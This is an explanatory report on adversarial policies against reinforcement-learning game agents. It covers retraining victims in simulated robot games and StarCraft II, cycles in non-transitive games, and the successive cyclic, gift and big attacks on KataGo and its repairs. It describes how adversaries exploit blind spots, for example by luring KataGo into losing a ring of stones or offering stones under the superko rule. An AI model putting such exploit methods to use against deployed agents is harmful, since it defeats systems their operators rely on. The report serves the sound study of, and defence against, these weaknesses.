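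They also varied the share of adversarial games from none to all, in steps of 10%. In general, a larger share made the victim more robust to the adversary but worse against ordinary opponents. In *You Shall Not Pass* and the penalty shootout, even 10% was enough to improve robustness. No single mix was best for every game, so a developer would have to find the right one by trial and error.

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, retraining against the study's strongest adversary raised the runner's win rate against the normal blocker from 62% to 72%, and the penalty kicker's against the normal goalkeeper from 71% to 87%. But the victims also trained against these normal opponents, so they may have learned to beat them in particular rather than become better players in general. In ant sumo, the victim's win rate against the normal opponent fell from 44% to 33%, even though it had practiced against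 that opponent.

The choice of adversary also affected how well the victim played against the normal opponent after retraining. The humanoid sumo wrestler originally won 93% of these games. It won 76% after retraining with adversaries from the 2019 method, 79% with adversaries from Guo and colleagues' method, and 95% with the imitation-based adversary.

### Does resistance carry over to another attack?

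Guo and colleagues also checked whether a victim retrained against one kind of adversary could resist another. They retrained some victims against adversaries from the 2019 method and others against adversaries from their own method, then tested both groups against the second kind of adversary. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or drew.

| Game | Original victim | Retrained against the 2019 method | Retrained against the new method |
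|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 26% | 35% | 68% |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 30% | 86% | 93% |
| Humanoid sumo | 63% | 71% | 90% |
| Ant sumo | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| *StarCraft II* | 2% | 4% | 89% |

Protection carried over well to other adversaries in *You Shall Not Pass* but hardly at all in *StarCraft II*. The *StarCraft II* agent retrained against the 2019 method avoided defeat in 87% of games against that method's adversary, so a developer who tested it only on that adversary would have thought the defence had worked. Small differences in the table mean little, because elsewhere the paper gives figures for the original victims up to 12 points lower than the table does.

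The victim's high share of wins and draws in the ant sumo row mostly reflects a quirk in the rules rather than robustness. If a robot falls without touching its opponent, the game is a draw. The adversary learned to throw itself to the ground, which denied the victim a win but kept its share of wins and draws high both before and after retraining. Guo and colleagues found that no mix of training games made the ant noticeably more robust. They concluded that the adversary was exploiting the rules, which retraining the victim can't change, rather than a weakness in the victim's policy.

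Guo and colleagues recommend retraining against the strongest adversary available, because their retrained victims could also resist the weaker adversaries from 2019. But someone may later find a stronger adversary, as *Imitating Opponent to Win* did the year after their paper. Retraining against the older attack gave partial protection against the newer one. Against the imitation-based adversary in the penalty shootout, the original kicker won 10% of games, a kicker retrained with Guo and colleagues' method won 52%, and one retrained against the imitation-based adversary itself won 91%. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the corresponding figures were 33%, 58% and 88%.

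Even these tests are fairly easy for the retrained victims, because the adversaries had all trained against the original victims and had no chance to adapt.

### Training with a view inside the victim

In the simulated football experiments, an adversary that could see the victim's internal activations learned faster, so such an adversary might also make a better training opponent. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2022), an earlier version of the football study, tested this idea on single simulated robots instead. A two-legged "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper were trained to move forward while adversaries disturbed their actions. Each robot trained in alternation with three adversaries, and one of them, picked at random, interfered in each training run.

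Casper and colleagues tested the agents without an adversary, measuring how well the robot still moved under 64 combinations of changes to its mass and the friction of its surroundings. For each kind of training, they trained 40 agents and kept the 20 that performed best at the end.

| Training | Half-cheetah's average reward | Hopper's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Adversaries without inside access | 914 | 645 |
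| Adversaries that saw the robot's activations and actions | 1,019 | 716 |

Inside access gave the best average for both robots, but the evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues compared it with the two alternatives on each robot, and only one of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. They call the improvements "only modest" in a workshop version of the paper. The experiment measured resistance to changes in physics, not to an opponent looking for weaknesses, so it does not show whether fine-tuning the football victims against their adversaries would have protected them.

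### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack stays the same after the defence is finished. An adaptive attacker trains a new adversary against the hardened victim. Fine-tuning has worked well against fixed attacks, apart from cases like ant sumo. This has some practical value because many people who want to beat a game program will copy a known trick instead of spending computing time on a new one, and fine-tuning against that trick will stop them.

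The developer is in a worse position against an adaptive attacker. In the 2019 experiment, each attack used the same amount of training as the defence, so the attacker could undo the developer's work with about the same effort. The attacker also needs only one of the weaknesses that the developer has to worry about. KataGo's developer faced the same problem after adding ring positions to the program's training.

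Timing also favours the attacker. Wu and colleagues point out that the developer of an online game can collect games against an adversary and retrain the agent, but can't do so after every match. Retraining takes many games, and the developer must also check that the agent still plays well against other opponents, so the released version keeps losing to the adversary in the meantime.

Gleave and colleagues nevertheless suggested that repeated fine-tuning might eventually protect a victim against a range of attacks, because the new adversaries had to win in a different way. For that to work, the victim would have to keep its resistance to old adversaries while learning to beat new ones.

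## Why can adversarial training go round in circles?

Repeated fine-tuning will protect a victim only if the gains from each round accumulate. In a non-transitive game they may not, because a policy that beats the latest opponent doesn't necessarily beat the earlier ones. The victim can therefore defeat each new adversary in turn and still end up no more robust than when it started.

### A loop in matching pennies

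In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret and then reveal their coins. Suppose the victim wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the victim shows heads with probability p and the adversary shows heads with probability q, the victim's expected score is

V(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The value of the game is zero, and at equilibrium both players show heads half the time.

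The players train in turn, each until it finds a best response to the other's current policy. The victim starts by always showing heads.

| Step | Who trains | Victim's policy | Adversary's policy | Trained player's score | Victim's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Heads | | | 1 |
| 1 | Adversary | Heads | Tails | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Victim | Tails | Tails | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Adversary | Tails | Heads | 1 | 1 |
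| 4 | Victim | Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 |

After four steps the victim is back at heads. Each round of training took the trained player from losing every game to winning every game, but the victim's exploitability stayed at 1 throughout, the highest possible value in this game.

Starting from a good policy doesn't help. A victim that shows heads half the time has an exploitability of 0, because every adversary breaks even against it. But if the adversary happens to show heads every time, a victim that trains against it will learn to do the same, which raises its exploitability from 0 to 1.

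Each of the victim's policies in the loop is poor, but their average is the equilibrium. Half of them play heads and half play tails, so a player who picked one at random before each game would play each side half the time. Fictitious play uses this fact by training each player against the average of its opponent's past policies.

### The argument against alternating retraining

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) use matching pennies in *PATROL* to show that retraining a victim and an adversary in turn may not converge. They add that even if it did, the final victim might be no stronger than the first. Suppose the second victim beats the first adversary, the second adversary beats the second victim, and the third victim beats the second adversary. The third victim could still lose to the first adversary.

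Ten rounds of alternating retraining did not settle on a fixed pair of policies in any of the four games tested: a simple numerical game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a version of *Pong*, and *StarCraft II*.

The argument proves that alternating retraining can fail, but not that it usually will. Matching pennies is an extreme case because any predictable player loses every game to the right opponent. In Go, by contrast, the players take turns and can see the whole board, so a perfect policy exists that needs no randomness, and a victim that found it would have no weaknesses left to fix.

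Training might still never find the equilibrium. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth shape that beats each of the other three but wins only half a point. The equilibrium would be to always play the new shape. But the best response to rock would still be paper, which wins a full point, so players who train only against the latest opponent would keep cycling through the original three shapes.

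The ten-round experiment is weaker evidence of circling than it looks. For the three larger games, Guo and colleagues tracked the adversary's win rate. In alternating training, each side trains until it beats the other, so this rate will swing up and down even if both sides are steadily improving. Evidence of a loop would have to come from games between late victims and early adversaries. Tseng and colleagues played such games after repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go. Victims with a little search could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, though not a new one, so they were not simply going in circles.

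### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games are partly like a race, where the faster runner beats everyone slower, and partly like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two parts. Let φ(v, w) be the average score of player v against player w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). The game is transitive if every player has a rating f and each score is just the difference in ratings:

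φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is cyclic if every player's average score over all opponents is zero, so that wins against some are balanced by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind considered here is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. If each player's rating is its average score, the transitive part is the difference between two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting that difference from their actual score.

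Here is an example with three players. Each row gives one player's scores, and the average includes a zero for playing against itself.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The split looks like this:

| Match | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
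|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C against A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors played for half a point, and here it outweighs the small differences in skill.

In a purely transitive game, anything that improves a player's score against one opponent improves it against all others. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on this, because it assumes that an agent that beats its previous version also beats all earlier versions. In the cyclic part of a game, a gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another.

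The attack on KataGo produced a loop of this kind, in which an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Suppose that KataGo always beats amateurs, amateurs always beat the adversary, and the adversary scores 0.95 a game against KataGo, as the cyclic adversary did at 4,096 visits. In a pool of these three players, all ratings are within 0.02 of zero, so the game is almost pure rock-paper-scissors.

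The result depends heavily on who is in the pool. With 98 equally matched amateurs instead of one, KataGo's rating rises to 0.97 and the adversary's falls to −0.97. The ratings now predict nearly every match correctly, except that they wrongly predict a crushing win for KataGo against the adversary. A game can therefore look transitive in a large pool of ordinary players even when one of the strongest has a disastrous weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock would seem simply worse than paper to someone who had never seen scissors.

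### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the amount of cycling in a game depends on how well the players play. Suppose all the possible strategies for a game were stacked in order of strength, with the stack wider where there is more cycling among strategies of similar strength. According to the paper, most games that people enjoy would be shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The stack widens in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

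Cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first encodes an identification number in the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single long cycle. For tic-tac-toe, the same method gives a cycle of 47 strategies.

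Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof shows what the rules allow, not what will happen in training. The guaranteed cycles also get shorter as players become more skilled, at least in tic-tac-toe. When Czarnecki and colleagues considered only players who look a fixed number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the players looked further.

To see whether real games have this shape, they built about 1,000 agents for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The agents searched to different depths, and some deliberately tried to lose. For a ninth game, *StarCraft II*, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They sorted the agents into clusters. The first cluster contained the agents that appear in a Nash equilibrium of the whole pool. They removed those agents and found an equilibrium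 among the rest to get the second cluster, and so on. A large cluster means that many agents of similar strength counter one another. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength.

Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, have a different shape. Players in Blotto secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the clusters kept growing as play improved because strong players have to randomise over more and more arrangements.

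Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern in over a billion games between people on two chess servers. They measured cluster sizes and counted three-way cycles. Non-transitivity was highest at ratings between 1300 and 1700, roughly where there were the most players, and declined towards both ends of the scale.

If games have this shape, training needs a wide variety of opponents in the middle and fewer near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a simple simulation on their tables of results. They kept a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in circles, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. A single opponent was enough in a purely transitive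 game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one. The critical size for a large game is hard to work out without searching the whole game.

Wang and colleagues point out that their attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with this picture. KataGo should be near the narrow tip, yet it is part of a loop with two much weaker players. The measurements above do little to rule out such loops, because the largest Go board had only 16 points and the chess data came from people playing many opponents, not from adversaries trained to beat one.

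The spinning top could still describe Go if KataGo is lower on it than its results suggest. A perfect player would be alone at the tip, and KataGo would share a cluster with the adversary and the amateur. In that case, a long record of wins against strong opponents is not good evidence that an agent has passed the wide part of the top.

### Cycles, forgetting and local equilibria

A retrained victim may lose to an adversary it used to beat because of the game itself or because of how neural networks learn. The two causes have different remedies.

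In a true cycle, beating one opponent requires losing to another. A player in matching pennies can't beat both an opponent who always shows heads and one who always shows tails, however large its network. The best it can do against both is randomise and break even on average.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when new training changes the weights that the skill depended on. In such cases a single policy could beat both the old and new opponents, but the network no longer plays it. One example is the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* that trained only against the collapsed blocker. It can see whether the blocker is standing or lying down, so the game allows it to handle both, as the runner trained on a mix of the two mostly did.

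Training stalls instead of circling when it reaches a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change to its policy, although a large change would help. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning continuous control through fictitious play, notes that training can stall even in a transitive game, either for this reason or because the network is too limited to represent a better policy. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves Go programs in a local equilibrium. An opponent that matches a program's strength and way of reasoning gives it little reason to explore, so the program may settle on a method of judging groups of stones that works for other shapes but fails when a group forms a ring.

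A developer can tell these problems apart by playing the victims from every round against the adversaries from every round. If old adversaries start winning again, the cause is a cycle or forgetting. The developer can then train one network against the old and new adversaries together. If the network learns to beat both, the earlier victim had forgotten something. If it can only break even, the game may contain a true cycle. A local equilibrium is harder to spot because the victim may go on beating every opponent it has met, so the developer needs a fresh adversary to find the weakness.

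### Training against past opponents

The usual remedy for cycles and forgetting is to keep old opponents in training. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train the simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. When two robots trained only against each other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never caught up. Training was more stable when each robot faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

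Bansal and colleagues also tested how far back the selection should go. For each type of body, they trained four sumo wrestlers and had them compete against one another. The table gives each wrestler's average win rate against the other three. The rates are low partly because many games were draws.

| Training opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
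| Most recent half of versions | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst result for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponent versions differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns little from beating it.

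Developers therefore have to balance older opponents against recent ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training agents that generalise, explains that choosing equally among all past policies prevents cycles but wastes many games on opponents that are too weak. Prioritised sampling is meant to reduce this waste by favouring opponents the agent still struggles against. Favouring recent opponents can instead leave the agent with too little variety. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained agents to play simulated badminton, progress tended to level off after about 3 million steps of training that favoured recent versions. The paper suggests that the agents may have become too specialised against a narrow style of play. For the next 3 million steps, training drew more heavily on older opponents.

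A more serious limitation is that past versions of an agent use only strategies it has already tried. The runner had trained against older blockers, but none of them prepared it for a blocker that lay in a heap.

Bansal and colleagues saw a related problem in long training runs, where agents became good at beating their particular opponent but did poorly against agents from other runs. They trained three wrestlers together, each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best one trained alone. Group training made little difference for the ant, perhaps because ants from separate runs fought in much the same way.

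Programs that learn from stored games, as KataGo does, can also keep old games in their training data. The robots can't do this, because their learning algorithm uses only games that the current policy has just played. In the repeated Go rounds, the victim's data included games from every earlier round, and Tseng and colleagues think this is why the victim kept beating old adversaries. But the adversaries also kept beating old victims, even though their own older games had dropped out of the data, so keeping old games isn't always necessary. It also isn't enough, because stored games include only attacks that someone has already found.

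### Recent measurements of forgetting

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained small drones as pursuers and evaders in simulation for 13 generations. They then played every generation of pursuers against every generation of evaders to measure how well the drones still performed against old opponents. Pursuers that had trained against a population of past evaders could still catch the early ones. Pursuers that had trained against only the latest evader were less able to do so. The researchers attributed the difference to forgetting and cycling, but these results can't separate the two.

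The final drones from each training method also played against those from the other methods. A method's score is the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader, averaged over three training runs.

| Training opponents | Score from the usual starting positions | Score from 60 other starting arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All past opponents equally | 0.40 | 0.19 |
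| All past opponents, with more weight on difficult ones | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Simply keeping old opponents helped much less when the drones started from unfamiliar positions. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because each method faced a different set of opponents. None of those opponents had trained specifically to beat the finished drones, so the scores measure how well skills carry over between opponents rather than how exploitable the drones are.

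An agent may still lose to its adversary even if training keeps it from forgetting old opponents. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained a wind-farm controller against an adversary that falsified the controller's sensor readings. Falsifying readings differs from making legal moves in a game, but the training faces the same difficulty. When the two sides took turns in an "arms race", the controller performed worst in the fourth round, which the paper attributes to the controller forgetting how to operate with accurate readings. The adversary forgot too, and its later versions disrupted a separate expert controller less than its first version had. Self-play avoided most of this forgetting and produced by far the strongest adversaries, but by the end of training the adversary was dominating the controller.

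## Did training KataGo on attack positions stop the attacks?

Between 2022 and 2024, KataGo went through several rounds of attack and repair. Its developer, David Wu, had to fix the program without making it worse at ordinary Go. Each repair stopped the attack it targeted, but the researchers then trained an adversary that won in another way, usually with a new version of the cyclic attack.

### A rule against early passing

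The first repair, by Wang and colleagues, used a hard-coded rule rather than training to block the passing attack. The rule stopped the attack completely, because the mistake always took the same form and a program can easily check whether it is about to pass. But the rule left the network unchanged, and Tseng and colleagues still switched it on when training later adversaries against KataGo at fewer than 100 visits, to keep them from learning the passing attack again.

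No similar rule could stop the cyclic attack that followed, because KataGo loses its ring of stones by playing ordinary moves elsewhere while the ring is in danger. A rule would have to detect the danger, which the network fails to do.

### Starting games in the middle of an attack

Rings seldom come up in self-play, so from December 2022 David Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, and the network learns from whether the ring survives. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. Go players online kept finding other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent.

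The method had already worked on a weakness unrelated to adversaries. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence, until the developer added positions from it to its training. According to Tseng and colleagues, 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that rarely arise otherwise.

Starting training games from chosen positions is efficient because every game contains the problem the network needs to train on. However, someone must know what the attack looks like before they can create the positions.

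### The May 2023 network

The new training worked against the original cyclic adversary, although that adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. The research project's page *Early adversarial training* gives results for a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of the new training. Without search, this network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, while the 2022 network had lost every game it played without search.

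Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. Someone who understands the attack would see little difference between the two, so KataGo had apparently learned something narrower than the general idea.

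KataGo lost less often when it searched more. At 100,000 visits it lost 7 of 40 games (17.5%), though with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had received about three times as much adversarial training as the May network. They started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different one. This adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

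The attack relies on two more features of Go. First, a group of stones becomes permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in either one would have no empty point next to it. Second, a rule called positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without a rule like this, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

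The adversary begins with a group that has only one eye and should therefore die. In the simplest version of the trick, three points in a row lie at the edge of this group, with a KataGo stone on the middle one.

| | Left point | Middle point | Right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo adds a stone | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
| The adversary captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
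| KataGo recaptures (illegal) | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the superko rule forbids the recapture. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary then fills the middle point, which makes the left point the group's second eye. KataGo can no longer capture the group, so it loses the territory it had predicted it would gain there.

KataGo could escape by first making a threat somewhere else. Once the adversary answered it, the board would be different and the recapture would be legal. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few threats available.

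The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it first offered the adversary two stones, which was still harmless, and it kept doing so over the following moves. The adversary then formed an eye for its group at the top of the board, which made offering more stones there disastrous. KataGo did so anyway at move 344. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

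Tseng and colleagues found the mistake hard to explain. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule. Perhaps the network had little chance to learn when the rule matters, because it so rarely decides a game.

The adversary searched slightly more than KataGo in these games, with 600 visits to KataGo's 512. This difference doesn't explain its wins, because the adversary still won more than half its games with only 64 visits.

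The gift attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits per move. The harm comes only a few moves after the gift, so a slightly longer search reveals it. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo's decisive mistake can come long before the capture. Pelrine, the researcher who had learned to play the original cyclic attack by hand, also learned the gift attack. He won with it only when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the gift.

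The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used just 4 visits. But David Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift games, so the weakness was not new. The adversary had probably learned to steer one particular network into those positions.

### Another ring in December 2023

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against successive KataGo releases from August to December. This "continuous" adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

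The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on ring positions stopped many versions of the attack from working and left the adversary with a narrow one that still did.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the attack also suggest that it had become harder. He needed more than twenty tries to beat the December network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring also threatened to cut off a valuable string of KataGo's stones, so the move made sense even to an opponent who had not noticed the danger to the ring. KataGo let him take the string, then missed its last chance to save the ring.

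### The repair of February 2024

The researchers told David Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from each to KataGo's training data. By May 2024, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than the original adversary's after the first repair. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

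Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. The new version won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They named it the "big" adversary because it lures KataGo into a larger, more oblong ring. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deeper search had come to require a lot of compute. Longer training might have produced a stronger attack.

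KataGo was already vulnerable to this attack before the February repair, but nobody had tried it. The big adversary also beat earlier networks. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, more than the continuous adversary that had trained against that network.

Pelrine found the big attack much easier to copy. He beat the December network on his third attempt, when it was using 4,096 visits instead of 512. He had more practice by then, but the difference in difficulty still suggests that a defence can make one version of an attack very hard while leaving another fairly easy.

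The table puts the tests in order. All the adversaries used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
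| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

### How much the training helped

Positional adversarial training stopped every attack whose positions the developer added to the training, but new versions of the cyclic attack still worked. The best new adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. These figures don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, and each figure is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

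The training made KataGo somewhat more robust. The 2022 network lost 82% of games even at a million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits. Deeper search thus seems to protect the newer network more, though a better adversary could narrow the gap.

Unlike the training in some of the robot experiments, training on attack positions did not obviously reduce KataGo's ordinary skill. Tseng and colleagues estimate that at 64 visits, the December 2023 and May 2024 networks would be rated 3,951 and 3,967 on a scale where the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The attack positions took up well under 1% of the self-play games, so KataGo still trained almost entirely on other positions.

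Perhaps the share of attack positions in the training was too small. The May 2024 network had received almost five times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, and it still lost most of its games to the big adversary. But the increase came largely from running the same programme for longer, so the result is only weak evidence of what a much larger share would do.

KataGo's remaining mistakes were elementary by human standards. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time. Against the ring attacks, the amateur would capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before losing the ring, and against the gift attack, they would not offer the gift.

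In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu says that KataGo now judges correctly the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Examples have not been enough because ring positions can differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, the number of empty points next to each group, and the number of groups fighting at once. These features combine into far too many cases for anyone to write out. The network seems to need examples of most of the combinations, whereas a person can often grasp the idea from a few.

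Getting most ring positions right may be enough for someone using KataGo to review ordinary games, because the rest will seldom come up. It helps much less against an adversary, which can learn to repeatedly reach a position that KataGo still gets wrong.

### KataGo since May 2024

Even in 2024, the researchers did not attack the strongest version of KataGo. The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's training site dates the first of a series of larger networks to 2 May that year. Tseng and colleagues left the larger networks out because their attack software could not run them without more engineering work.

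KataGo's training has continued since then. The May 2024 network had learned from 4.3 billion rows of training data, each recording a position from a game, and the newest main-run network listed on the site had learned from 5.9 billion. Outside contributors provided a strong new network in March 2026 and an even larger one in April, which KataGo began using to generate self-play games. The site rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, so its ratings do not measure resistance to adversaries.

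Training to fix KataGo's blind spots and misjudged positions also continued through 2025, so one privately trained network might lack some of the fixes, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. The page does not give the number of cyclic positions involved. It also says that very small networks may be especially weak when large groups are racing to capture each other, a kind of fight that Go networks in general already have trouble with.

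KataGo's network design has also changed. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers, the type of network behind large language models, although the game-playing engine could not yet run them. A later release included a transformer network. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, adopted it and reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

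Better reading of ordinary fights might help against cyclic attacks, but the evidence is inconclusive. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a partly transformer-based network cut the cyclic attack's measured success from 70% to 24%, but the test used 24 recorded games, so the attacker could not adapt to the new defence. A cyclic adversary beat a transformer-based Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained.

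There appears to be no published attempt to train an adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so nobody knows how well they would resist one. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. His win doesn't answer the question, because he seems to have won by ordinary strong play, not by a ring or gift attack.

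## Do repeated rounds of attack and defence produce a robust player?

KataGo's developer repaired the program after other people found ways to beat it. Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic version, which they call iterated adversarial training. They trained a victim to beat an adversary, trained a new adversary to beat the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds, hoping that eventually no new attack would work. The final victim could beat every adversary it had trained against, but three new adversaries learned to beat it, and one of them still won 42% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits per move.

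Unlike in KataGo's own defence, the victim plays whole games against the adversary, so nobody has to understand the attack first. Tseng and colleagues also made adversarial games a much larger share of the training, because they were more willing than KataGo's developer to give up some strength in ordinary games.

### How each round worked

The experiment started with the original cyclic adversary and the June 2022 KataGo network, which had never trained on ring positions. In the first round, a copy of the KataGo network trained against the cyclic adversary and became the first victim. A copy of the cyclic adversary then trained against that victim and became the first adversary. Every later round continued from the previous round's networks. The second victim trained against the first adversary, and the second adversary then trained against the second victim. The opponent was always a frozen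 copy.

Each victim played 82% of its training games against itself, to preserve its general skill, and 18% against the latest adversary. A self-play game provides twice as much data on choosing moves, because the victim learns from both sides, so self-play made up about 90% of that data. Tseng and colleagues chose this share after trying mixtures with between 25% and 99% self-play data. At 80% or less, the network often became much worse at ordinary Go, and at 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. They also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a tenth of KataGo's default, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength.

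The researchers stopped training a victim when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. They then chose the saved version with the highest win rate, favouring versions for which those saved just before and after also did well. They trained each adversary until it won most of its games against a victim that used a certain number of visits, or until it reached a compute limit. These limits varied between rounds.

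The size of the training window probably helped the victims retain the ability to beat old adversaries. KataGo's training method samples from a sliding window of recent data, and the victim's window, which started at 68 million rows, happened to be large enough to hold the games from all earlier rounds.

### Results against known adversaries

Every victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, the victims could usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds too.

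The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, though, even against opponents that play Go badly. The first victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers trained it for another 47 in the hope that it would start winning every game. Victims that searched very little also kept losing to known adversaries. In the last round, training against the eighth adversary raised the victim's win rate against it at 8 visits from 49% to only 74%.

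### Fresh attacks on the final victim

The ninth adversary tests the finished defence because it trained against the ninth and final victim, and no later victim trained against it. It won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. Its training, including what was carried over from earlier adversaries, took 26% as much compute as the victim's.

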